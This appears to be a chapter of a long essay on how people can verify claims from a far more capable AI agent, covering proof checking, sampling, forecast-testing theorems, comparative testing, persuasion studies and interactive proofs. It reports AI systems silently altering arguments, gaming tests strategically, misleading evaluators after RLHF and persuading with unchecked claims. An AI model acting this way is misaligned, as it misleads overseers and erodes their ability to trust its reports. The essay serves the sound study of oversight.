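Verifying a theorem also does not show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI system a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and is negative at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the system used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned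 a valid proof. The system had to produce code that Lean would accept, and Lean does not compare the code with the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced in September 2026. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. At another, the two reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept these mismatches, but one who hopes to learn from the agent's explanation, or to judge the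 agent's honesty by whether the explanation is accurate, has to check the explanation separately.

The kernel also can't check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. The announcement would have been wrong even if every proof had passed a checker.

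### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased AI model produced most of the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the collection's own figures, which show that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for all ten results it released in August.

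OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, this is some evidence that its internal checks work, although it ran them after publication.

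By late November, independent mathematicians had examined only a small part of the collection in depth. Liu describes a test of OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. In each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked, though a proof with a mistake can still reach a true conclusion. Liu works with the people who built the tool, so an outside replication would be useful. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicts that most of the 722 will prove correct or fixable and that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for new techniques and left their validity for later study.

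Mathematicians may also start using a result before anyone has confirmed it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. Nobody had yet verified the proof. If it is wrong, any work that depends on it fails too, as happened with the sign error.

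Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. A proof that passes the kernel is valid even if a thousand other attempts failed. Someone who sees three thriving projects, by contrast, has to worry about how many failures the agent left out. The model's missing failures still matter for judging how good it is at mathematics and for judging its unverified proofs, because anyone who picks the most convincing results out of thousands will also pick the most convincing mistakes.

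OpenAI has made at least one claim that outsiders cannot check until the proof is released. In late October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### How much a spot check can show

An assessor who cannot check every claim can check a random sample. If a proportion p of the agent's claims is false, the probability that a sample of n claims contains no false ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ.

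| Random checks | Chance of missing every error if 2% of claims are false | If 10% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80% | 31% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 5% | almost 0 |

An agent that is wrong about one claim in fifty would still pass fifty checks in a row more than a third of the time. It takes about 150 checks to bring the chance of finding no errors down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for that level of assurance is 3 divided by the error rate, so an assessor looking for one false claim in a thousand needs about 3,000. The OSVerify test used 11 manuscripts, which is too few to give much assurance about the rest. Even a random sample of 11 would have a 31% chance of containing no false main conclusions if one in ten were false across the whole collection.

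The formula also assumes that a check always catches a false claim. If 2% of the claims in a collection are false and a referee catches only half of the false claims they check, 50 checks will find no false claims about 61% of the time.

Some errors matter more than others. Suppose one of 1,000 results is faulty and 300 others depend on it. An assessor who picks 50 at random, and checks only whether each follows from the results it cites, has a 5% chance of picking the faulty one. The assessor will probably find no errors, even though almost a third of the results are unsupported.

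The calculation fails, however large the sample, when all the errors are among claims the assessor cannot check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which the assessor can check 800, and all 20 false claims are among the other 200. The assessor could check all 800 and find no errors, although one in ten of the remaining claims is false.

Errors may be more common among the claims that people can't check. Subjects that are hard to check are often hard to get right, and the agent gets less correction on them, so its mistakes last longer. An agent that knows which claims people can check may also deliberately take care only with those. Even if every result with a Lean proof in OpenAI's manuscripts were correct, that would not show that the others were sound, because the results that somebody managed to formalise may also have been the ones with the clearest arguments.

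An agent has a reason to be careful with all its claims if it knows that any of them might be checked. The assessor can therefore make the agent commit to every claim before drawing a sample to check, and keep the choice secret until then. It also helps to set aside money and time to check a few of the most difficult claims, however much the checks take. But including a claim in the draw achieves nothing if there is no way to check it.

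### Work that resists checking

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

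A person with no knowledge of the subject can see that a program runs and produces a table of results, but it takes far more knowledge to judge whether the experiment was the right one and whether the table answers the question. There are only two cases here, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard on any answer that differs from theirs. Still, the original authors were in a position to object, and there would have been no such authors to ask if the agent had been working on a question that no human had studied.

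Strategy is hard to check for another reason. People can observe the outcome of a strategic decision, but the outcome may be weak evidence of whether the decision was good. A plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, and a reckless plan sometimes works. Nobody can fight the same war again to find out what the rejected plan would have achieved. If the distant mind advises people at home to abandon a project and they do, they will never see how the project would have turned out.

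In philosophy there is often no outcome to wait for, but a proof checker can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used automated provers on a version of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms. This did not settle whether God exists, because people disagree about the axioms. A philosophical claim about every case can also be fairly easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two examples of people who have a justified true belief but seem not to have knowledge, and most philosophers gave up the idea that knowledge is simply justified true belief. Failing to find a counterexample, however many times people try, does not establish a claim about every case.

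In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares philosophy to a kind of machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints an answer and halts, while these machines can go back and change what they have printed. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final answer is right, but an observer can never be sure that it has made its last change. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, because people keep revising their views as new arguments and counterarguments appear, and they have no reliable way to tell when they have reached the right answer.

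Some philosophical questions do seem to get settled, and an argument that has survived centuries of criticism seems to deserve more confidence than a new one. But this helps least with a more capable agent, because its arguments will often be new and our own critics may be unable to find the objections that would defeat them. An assessor could follow every step of the agent's long argument for a philosophical conclusion (or a moral one, which raises further problems), find no mistake, and still not know whether a better critic would have found one.

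## Testing an agent by its track record

An assessor who cannot check an agent's latest claim can still check how its earlier claims turned out. If those claims were definite, such as the date of an eclipse, the assessor can mostly just count how many were right. But an honest agent will often have to give probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If the agent gives a 30% chance of drought next year and the drought comes, 30% may still have been the right figure. The assessor therefore has to judge many such forecasts together.

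### Calibration

The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability they give. Many human experts fail this standard. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

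Meeting the standard is weaker evidence about an agent than failing it. Suppose it rains every other day and three people forecast the weather. The first two forecasters come from an example in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023).

| Forecaster | Day 1 (rain) | Day 2 (dry) | Day 3 (rain) | Day 4 (dry) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
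| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Every day, Ben gives the overall frequency of rain (the base rate) as his forecast. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Cara is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 75%, but she can tell wet days from dry ones.

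The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. Ben is off by 0.5 every day, so his score is 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration score measures how far each forecast probability is from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was among days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart argue that expertise shows in refinement, and that testers should therefore use the Brier score and not calibration alone.

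An assessor can correct poor calibration without knowing anything about the weather. After a few weeks of Cara's forecasts, the assessor can learn to read her "75%" as "certain". Foster and Hart prove that if you replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast, you remove the calibration part of the error in the long run, whatever the weather does. This method can't repair Ben's forecasts, because they don't distinguish one day from another.

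The Brier score has limits too. If rain is as random as a coin toss, nobody can do better than 0.25 in the long run, so Ben's score could come from ignorance or from perfect knowledge of an unpredictable climate. The ranking can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another standard rule. Each kind of decision has its own scoring rule, based on how much harm each mistake does, so a farmer and a sailor may rank the same two forecasters differently.

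### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

Ben at least had to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing even this, whatever the weather turns out to be. A strategic forecaster is one who knows nothing about the subject but chooses forecasts to pass the test.

The strategic forecaster has to choose each forecast partly at random. If they followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The opponent can't do this if they have to choose the day's weather before the random draw.

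One simple method, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each, recording whether it has rained too often or too seldom on the days that got that figure. If it has rained exactly as often as some figure predicts, the forecaster uses that figure. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40% and 50%, such that it has rained too often on the 40% days and too seldom on the 50% days, because it can't rain too seldom on the 0% days or too often on the 100% days. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If it then rains, a forecast of 40% increases the error in that figure's tally, while a forecast of 50% reduces it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the expected increase and decrease nearly cancel in either case, so the errors shrink as a proportion of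 the days.

A more careful assessor could look for patterns. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking only those days would expose the forecaster. The economists Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2003 that adding such checks does not solve the problem, because a strategic forecaster can eventually satisfy every one that a computer program could carry out.

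### Why other tests fail as well

Calibration might just be a bad test. In 2003 Sandroni showed that the trouble is much more general, and he and Wojciech Olszewski later extended the result. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The tester examines one forecaster and has no rival's forecasts to compare.
2. The test gives its verdict after a finite number of observations, which the tester can state in advance.
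3. Whatever process generates the data, a forecaster who truthfully states its probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. The tester rules out no process beforehand.
4. The forecaster knows the test and may choose forecasts by lot, and the data do not depend on the result of the draw.

If all four hold, a strategic forecaster can randomise so that they pass the test with probability at least 1 − ε (or as close to that as they like) on every possible sequence of data, which makes them as safe from failing as a true expert.

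A one-day test shows how the third assumption undermines testing. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% and an expert says so. If the test failed that answer on wet days, it would fail the expert half the time, and the same is true of dry days. The test therefore has to pass "50%" whether or not it rains, so someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass by giving that answer.

For longer tests, the proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the data. Suppose Nature picks at random between several processes, and the forecaster knows the odds. The combination is itself a process, with definite probabilities for every sequence of data. The forecaster can state those probabilities and pass, because the test has to pass anyone who states the truth. So the forecaster has a good reply to any strategy of Nature's that it knows. The minimax theorem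 of game theory then implies that the forecaster has a single method of choosing forecasts at random that does about as well against every choice Nature could make, without knowing which it made.

Keeping the choice of test secret helps less than one might hope, because if the forecaster knows the odds with which the tester will pick each of several tests, the mixture is itself a test that meets the assumptions. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) also considers a tester and a forecaster who choose at the same moment. In its two-day example, the test has to pass true experts with probability at least 3/8. A strategic forecaster who foresees the tester's choice can pass with probability close to 3/8, but a tester who foresees the forecaster's choice can hold that probability to 2/8. The advantage goes to whoever anticipates the other better, and someone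 assessing a more capable mind should not count on being that party.

These results show what a forecaster could do, but not that it is easy. Tetlock's pundits could have used a calibrated strategy and evidently did not. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This gives some protection against a human pretender, but less against an agent whose computing power the assessor cannot estimate. An agent that passed would at least have shown that it was very good at computing.

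### Beating a benchmark by ruling out one history

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a likelihood-ratio test simple enough to work through by hand. The tester chooses a benchmark forecast that gives every possible weather history some probability, then waits n days. The forecaster passes if they gave the weather that occurred a higher probability than the benchmark did.

Suppose a benchmark forecasts whether each of three days will be wet or dry by treating each day as a fair coin toss, so it gives each of the eight possible histories a probability of 12.5%. A strategic forecaster picks one history at random, say wet-dry-wet, and declares it impossible. They divide its 12.5% equally among the other seven, raising each to about 14.3%. The forecaster then beats the benchmark unless the history they ruled out happens, which has a 1 in 8 chance.

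Over n days there are 2ⁿ histories, so the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, that is more than 99.9%. The trick works against any benchmark of this kind because the forecaster can scale up the probabilities of the histories that remain.

Over ten days, the forecaster beats the benchmark only narrowly, giving the actual history a probability of 1/1,023 where the benchmark gives 1/1,024. The tester could require the forecast to give the actual history at least ten times the probability that the benchmark gives it. No forecast can do that for a set of histories whose total probability under the benchmark is more than 10%, because the forecast's own probabilities would then add up to more than 100%. So no strategy can guarantee an ignorant forecaster more than a 10% chance of passing. Someone who knows that each day has a 90% chance of rain, independently of the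 others, would pass this stricter test about 97% of the time over 30 days.

But if the weather really behaves like a fair coin, an expert who says so will always fail, because their forecast matches the benchmark. The stricter test keeps out pretenders only because it also fails some true experts. To use it, the tester needs grounds for thinking that the true probabilities are not close to the benchmark.

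### Restricting what the agent may predict

The simplest restriction is to accept only definite predictions. An ignorant forecaster who has to say "wet" or "dry" for each of ten days has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, whereas in Pomatto's example that was the chance of failing. Eclipses make good tests because an ignorant forecaster is so unlikely to predict them correctly by guessing. But the assessor has to know that a competent forecaster could be certain of the answers, or the test may fail everyone.

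Pomatto works out which restrictions on the admitted laws are enough for a test to tell experts from ignorant forecasters. A law gives a probability to every possible history, and he calls the set of admitted laws a paradigm. A paradigm is testable if, for every ε > 0, there is a finite test that meets two conditions. If the true law is in the paradigm, an expert who states it passes with probability at least 1 − ε. An ignorant forecaster has no strategy that guarantees a probability of passing greater than ε.

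His condition uses an imaginary observer who knows the paradigm but not which of its laws is true. She spreads her belief over the laws and forecasts with their weighted average. The paradigm is testable exactly when she can spread her belief so that, for every law, some event has a probability near 1 under that law but near 0 under her forecast. A forecaster then passes the test by giving the observed data a higher probability than she did.

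For example, suppose the assessor knows that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, but doesn't know that chance and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A forecaster has to name one figure for it. After 1,000 days, a forecaster who named the true figure passes about 99% of the time. A forecaster who guessed passes only if the guess is within about four percentage points of the observed frequency, so no guessing strategy can guarantee more than about an 8% chance of passing. This margin shrinks as the number of days increases.

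The test stops working if the assessor lets forecasters say that the chance is 30% or 70% and that they are not sure which, even though this seems a reasonable way to allow for honest uncertainty. A strategic forecaster can then announce the observer's own average, and the test has to pass that answer because it is now one of the admitted laws and might be true. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their impossibility result holds for any paradigm that contains all mixtures of its members, given a technical condition (compactness) that this paradigm meets.

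Knowing roughly what the true law is doesn't help either. Pomatto shows that a paradigm is not testable if it consists of a best guess and laws close to it, as judged by a standard measure of how hard two laws are to tell apart. Any average of these laws is also close to the guess, so the observer can't provide a benchmark that differs enough from it.

Another approach is to give the agent time to learn before testing its predictions. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test in which the forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed forecaster passes, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test. The assessor has to know that the process is learnable, meaning that data eventually reveal its pattern, and that after enough learning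 new evidence hardly changes predictions about the distant future.

In each of these cases, the assessor needs to know something true about the subject before the test begins. Relying on such knowledge may be reasonable for rainfall, but it is risky with a far more capable agent, which may have discovered that the truth lies outside the assessor's paradigm. For example, a physicist in 1890 who accepted only theories that make definite predictions would have had to reject quantum mechanics.

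### Asking for the whole theory in advance

Most tests use only the forecasts an agent made as events unfolded. The assessor could instead ask the agent on the first day for a complete theory, stating what it would predict after every possible history, including those that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this allows a test that true experts pass and no strategic forecaster can be sure of passing. Their proof that no strategy guarantees a pass relied on the continuum hypothesis, a disputed mathematical axiom. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that does not need the axiom.

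An assessor can test an agent by its track record without knowing anything about the process that generates the data, but must be willing to wait. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, for any number of days, a strategic forecaster can choose a theory at random that will probably survive that long, whatever the data. A pretender can therefore probably keep a false reputation for a century. The assessor may eventually catch them, but there is no date by which this must happen. Even with endless data, the pretender can pick any probability law in advance and arrange to pass on a set of histories to which that law gives a probability as close to 1 as they like.

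The distant mind could send a theory in this form only if someone at home could store and read it. A complete theory of ten days' weather has to cover 1,024 histories, and a theory of a hundred days' weather has to cover more than 10³⁰. A short formula can sometimes cover them all, but the assessor must be able to work out what it predicts.

### Comparing several forecasters

Comparing forecasters can expose errors that judging each one alone would miss. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a test called cross-calibration, which groups the days by what all the forecasters said. Suppose that on 100 days one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The frequency on those days cannot match both figures. If unemployment rises on 40 of them, that counts against the second forecaster, however well calibrated they look when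 judged alone.

A true expert always passes this test in the long run, whatever the others do. A false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a small set of true laws, whatever strategy they use. ("Small" has a technical meaning here. The set could still contain the actual law, for instance if the false expert happens to make nearly correct forecasts.)

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compare likelihoods instead. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and the forecaster with the higher product wins. In the unemployment example, the first forecaster's product is about 9.6 times the second's. Feinberg and Stewart explain that this method has a deadline that does not depend on the false expert's strategy. The false expert will probably lose unless their forecasts are close to the truth in all but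 a fixed number of periods.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival makes such a difference. A lone strategic forecaster can avoid detection because, when Nature picks a process at random, forecasting the average of the possible processes counts as telling the truth. But an informed rival knows which process Nature picked, so the rival's forecast does better than the average, and the tester can see this.

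The assessor has to know that at least one forecaster is an expert, but not which one. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that if a test is meant to pick out whoever knows the truth, and nobody does, the forecasters can each, without consulting one another, produce false forecasts that pass. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of cross-calibration prevents two false experts from both passing, except on a small set of histories. But it fails some true experts, and two false experts who can coordinate their random choices can act as one forecaster and both pass.

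This is a problem for the people at home because the distant mind has no rival of similar ability. If it offered to split itself in two and let the halves compete, the halves could easily coordinate.

### From tested questions to untested ones

Even if the assessor overcomes these difficulties and establishes that the agent is an expert on rainfall, eclipses and unemployment, the assessor still won't have established whether the agent's inexplicable projects are going well, which is what the people at home wanted to know.

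A long track record on checkable questions may not be evidence that an agent is reliable on questions nobody can check. Suppose the agent has answered 100 checkable questions correctly. It might be reliable about everything, or it might be reliable about checkable questions and poor at the rest, perhaps because it was only ever corrected on the checkable ones. Both hypotheses predict 100 correct answers, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The assessor should rule out the hypothesis that the agent is incompetent at everything, but should be no surer than before which of these two is true, even after another thousand correct answers of the same sort.

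The assessor may still have good reason to favour the first hypothesis at the outset. If an astronomer predicts a hundred eclipses correctly, they probably understand how the moon moves, and that understanding also applies to eclipses nobody now alive will see. The inference is good because the tested and untested eclipses depend on the same mechanism, which we know independently of the astronomer's record. We do not know that rainfall and the distant mind's projects depend on a common mechanism.

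The same gap appears when an observer tries to predict what an agent will do. Suppose people have watched an agent look after a harbour. The barometer's needle is low on 20% of days, a storm follows on 90% of those days, and the agent closes the storm shutters whenever the needle is low. On a randomly chosen day, a child pushes the needle down by hand, and the agent knows it. Whether the agent closes the shutters depends on whether it believes a low needle causes storms or is only a sign of them, and its past behaviour fits either belief.

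If the agent is competent, the record sets some limits. On the 20% of days when the needle would have been low anyway, pushing it changes nothing, and storms on those days make up 18% of all days. On the other 80%, nobody has seen what the agent expects to follow a push, so the probability it assigns to a storm after a push could be anything from 18% to 98%. If closing the shutters is so little trouble that the agent does it whenever the risk is above 10%, observers can predict that it will close them, but they can't predict what it will do if it waits for a risk of 50%.

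*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) derives bounds of this kind for AI agents in new conditions. It assumes only that the agent is competent, and shows that the bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. Behaviour in the new conditions is "weakly predictable" if observers can prove that at least one of the agent's options is worse for it than another. The bounds are looser if the agent is only approximately competent, but information about how it makes decisions, such as a diagram of what it believes causes what, could tighten them. The paper studies what an agent will choose, not whether its claims are true, but anyone who extrapolates from a track record to new conditions must also make assumptions that go beyond the record.

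Experiments on AI systems have had mixed results on how well ability carries over. In 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, some of them wrong. On language tasks GPT-4 did clearly better than the weaker model, though usually worse than when it trained on correct answers. It gained much less at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions, such as school science, often answered hard questions nearly as well as models trained on hard ones.

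These results are encouraging for an assessor who can supply only easy questions or imperfect answers. But in both studies the researchers had the correct answers to the hard questions and used them to measure success. The models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar subjects, and no such writing exists for questions beyond human reach. Burns's team also warned that a stronger model might learn what its supervisor would say more easily than what is true. Both give the same answers on questions the supervisor can judge correctly. Ability can also fail in unexpected places within a single well-defined task. Go programs stronger than any human, for example, have had weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

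An assessor can partly test whether an agent's reliability carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. They can collect the agent's answers to questions nobody could check at the time, wait until better instruments or the passage of years make some of them checkable, and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on questions it knew people could check. If it did as well on the first group as on the second, it is less likely to be reliable only when somebody can correct it. The test works only if the agent cannot tell in advance which questions will become checkable. It also leaves out the questions that never become checkable, which may be harder than the ones that do.

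## Arguments, cross-examination and debate

A track record is little help on questions nobody can check, and on those the agent will usually offer an argument instead. Suppose the distant mind sends home a long argument for one of its projects and convinces everyone who reads it. How much weight their conviction deserves depends on how likely the agent would have been to convince them if the project were a bad one.

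### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Suppose an agent can convince its readers of 95% of the true claims it argues for and 90% of the false ones. Their being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, which moves them from even odds to 51%. A clumsier agent might convince them of 60% of true claims and only 10% of false ones. When that agent convinces them, the ratio is 6, and readers who started at even odds should be 86% confident. Being convinced is much better evidence when a worse arguer does the convincing. If an agent can argue either side equally well, its readers can only draw inferences from which side it chose, and they could have done that from a bare report of its conclusion.

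In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first posted in 2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why he came to think it would be a terrible habit to accept a conclusion, however unwelcome, once somebody has proved it. A friend of his had called this a skill and complained that too few people have it. Alexander expects that he could out-argue most uneducated people, so if they accepted every argument they could not answer, they would end up believing whatever he wanted them to.

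Alexander had been in the listener's position himself when he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised chronology of the ancient world. He found Velikovsky convincing, then the critics, then the replies to the critics. Other unorthodox historians persuaded him too, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that on subjects where he can't tell good arguments from bad ones, he should ignore the arguments and keep the view he started with. This policy also shuts out sound arguments, and it is least useful to people who have no settled view to go back to, such as anyone at home reading about projects they have never heard of.

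*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that people treat the feeling of clarity, which normally comes with understanding, as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get them to stop checking too early. If the distant mind's message suddenly seems to make sense of everything, its readers have learned that it is well written for people like them, but not whether it is true.

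AI systems may already be better than people at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased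 donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

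The experiments tested opinions about policy, which have no answer key, and the persuaders argued for stances they had been given. The results therefore don't measure how often an AI could talk people out of a true belief and into a false one. The AI's effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. But accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, as one would expect if being persuaded were almost no evidence that a claim is true (a likelihood ratio near 1). Based on these results, assessors can take the simple precaution of limiting how much the agent may write and how fast.

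### Training an agent to win approval

An AI system might become persuasive without anybody intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots by rewarding the kind of answers people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used models far weaker than today's.

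In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, with the option of running it on tests of their own. Wen's team trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval and compared the evaluators' judgements before and after. These are the proportions of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as right:

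| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded for arguments like those that had convinced judges on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded for what chatbot users generally prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers hardly became more accurate. The trained models invented statistics in some of their arguments. Some of their faulty programs were so tangled that the students gave up reading them and relied on a few tests of their own, all of which passed.

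But the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that assigned rewards was never given the passage. They re-ran one of the three settings with the full passage and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by losing accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

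So the 2024 figures are poor evidence about how ordinary training turns out, but better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the rewards cannot see the facts and can reward only plausibility. The people at home cannot see the distant mind's projects either, so if they give it resources whenever a message convinces them, they reward it for sending convincing messages.

### Questions a bluffer cannot answer

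An assessor can often learn more by asking questions than by listening, if the assessor already knows the answers and the agent can't guess them.

Suppose the assessor is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to them. The agent says one is red and the other green. The assessor puts the balls behind their back, decides by a secret coin toss whether to swap them, then holds them out again and asks the agent whether they were swapped. If the balls differ in colour, an agent with normal sight will be right every time. If they don't, the agent can only guess, with a half chance of being right each time. The probability of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

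Even an assessor who began by giving the claim one chance in a thousand should now put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The test can shift the odds this far because each new coin toss gives a bluffer another chance to fail. Section 2 showed that 20 cheerful reports can't do this. The assessor also doesn't need to judge the agent's honesty, since wanting to deceive somebody does not improve a guess. A bluffer can't hedge like the strategic forecaster in Section 4, because the only answers allowed are "swapped" and "not swapped". An assessor who expects an honest agent to slip occasionally can ask for at least 18 right answers out of 20, which a bluffer manages about once in 5,000 attempts.

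The test shows that the agent can tell the balls apart, but not that it does so by colour, since it could be relying on a scratch on one of them. The toss also has to stay secret. A bluffer who reads the assessor's face or notices a shoulder move will pass without seeing any difference between the balls, and secrets are harder to keep from a more capable agent.

### Catching a lie about a sum nobody can add up

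In a procedure that computer scientists call an interactive proof, an assessor can use random questions to expose a false claim about a total, even when the total has far too many terms for the assessor to add.

In a small example, the agent claims that the four values of 3xy + x + 2y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, add up to 11. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which actually add up to 9. The assessor wants to test the claim without adding them.

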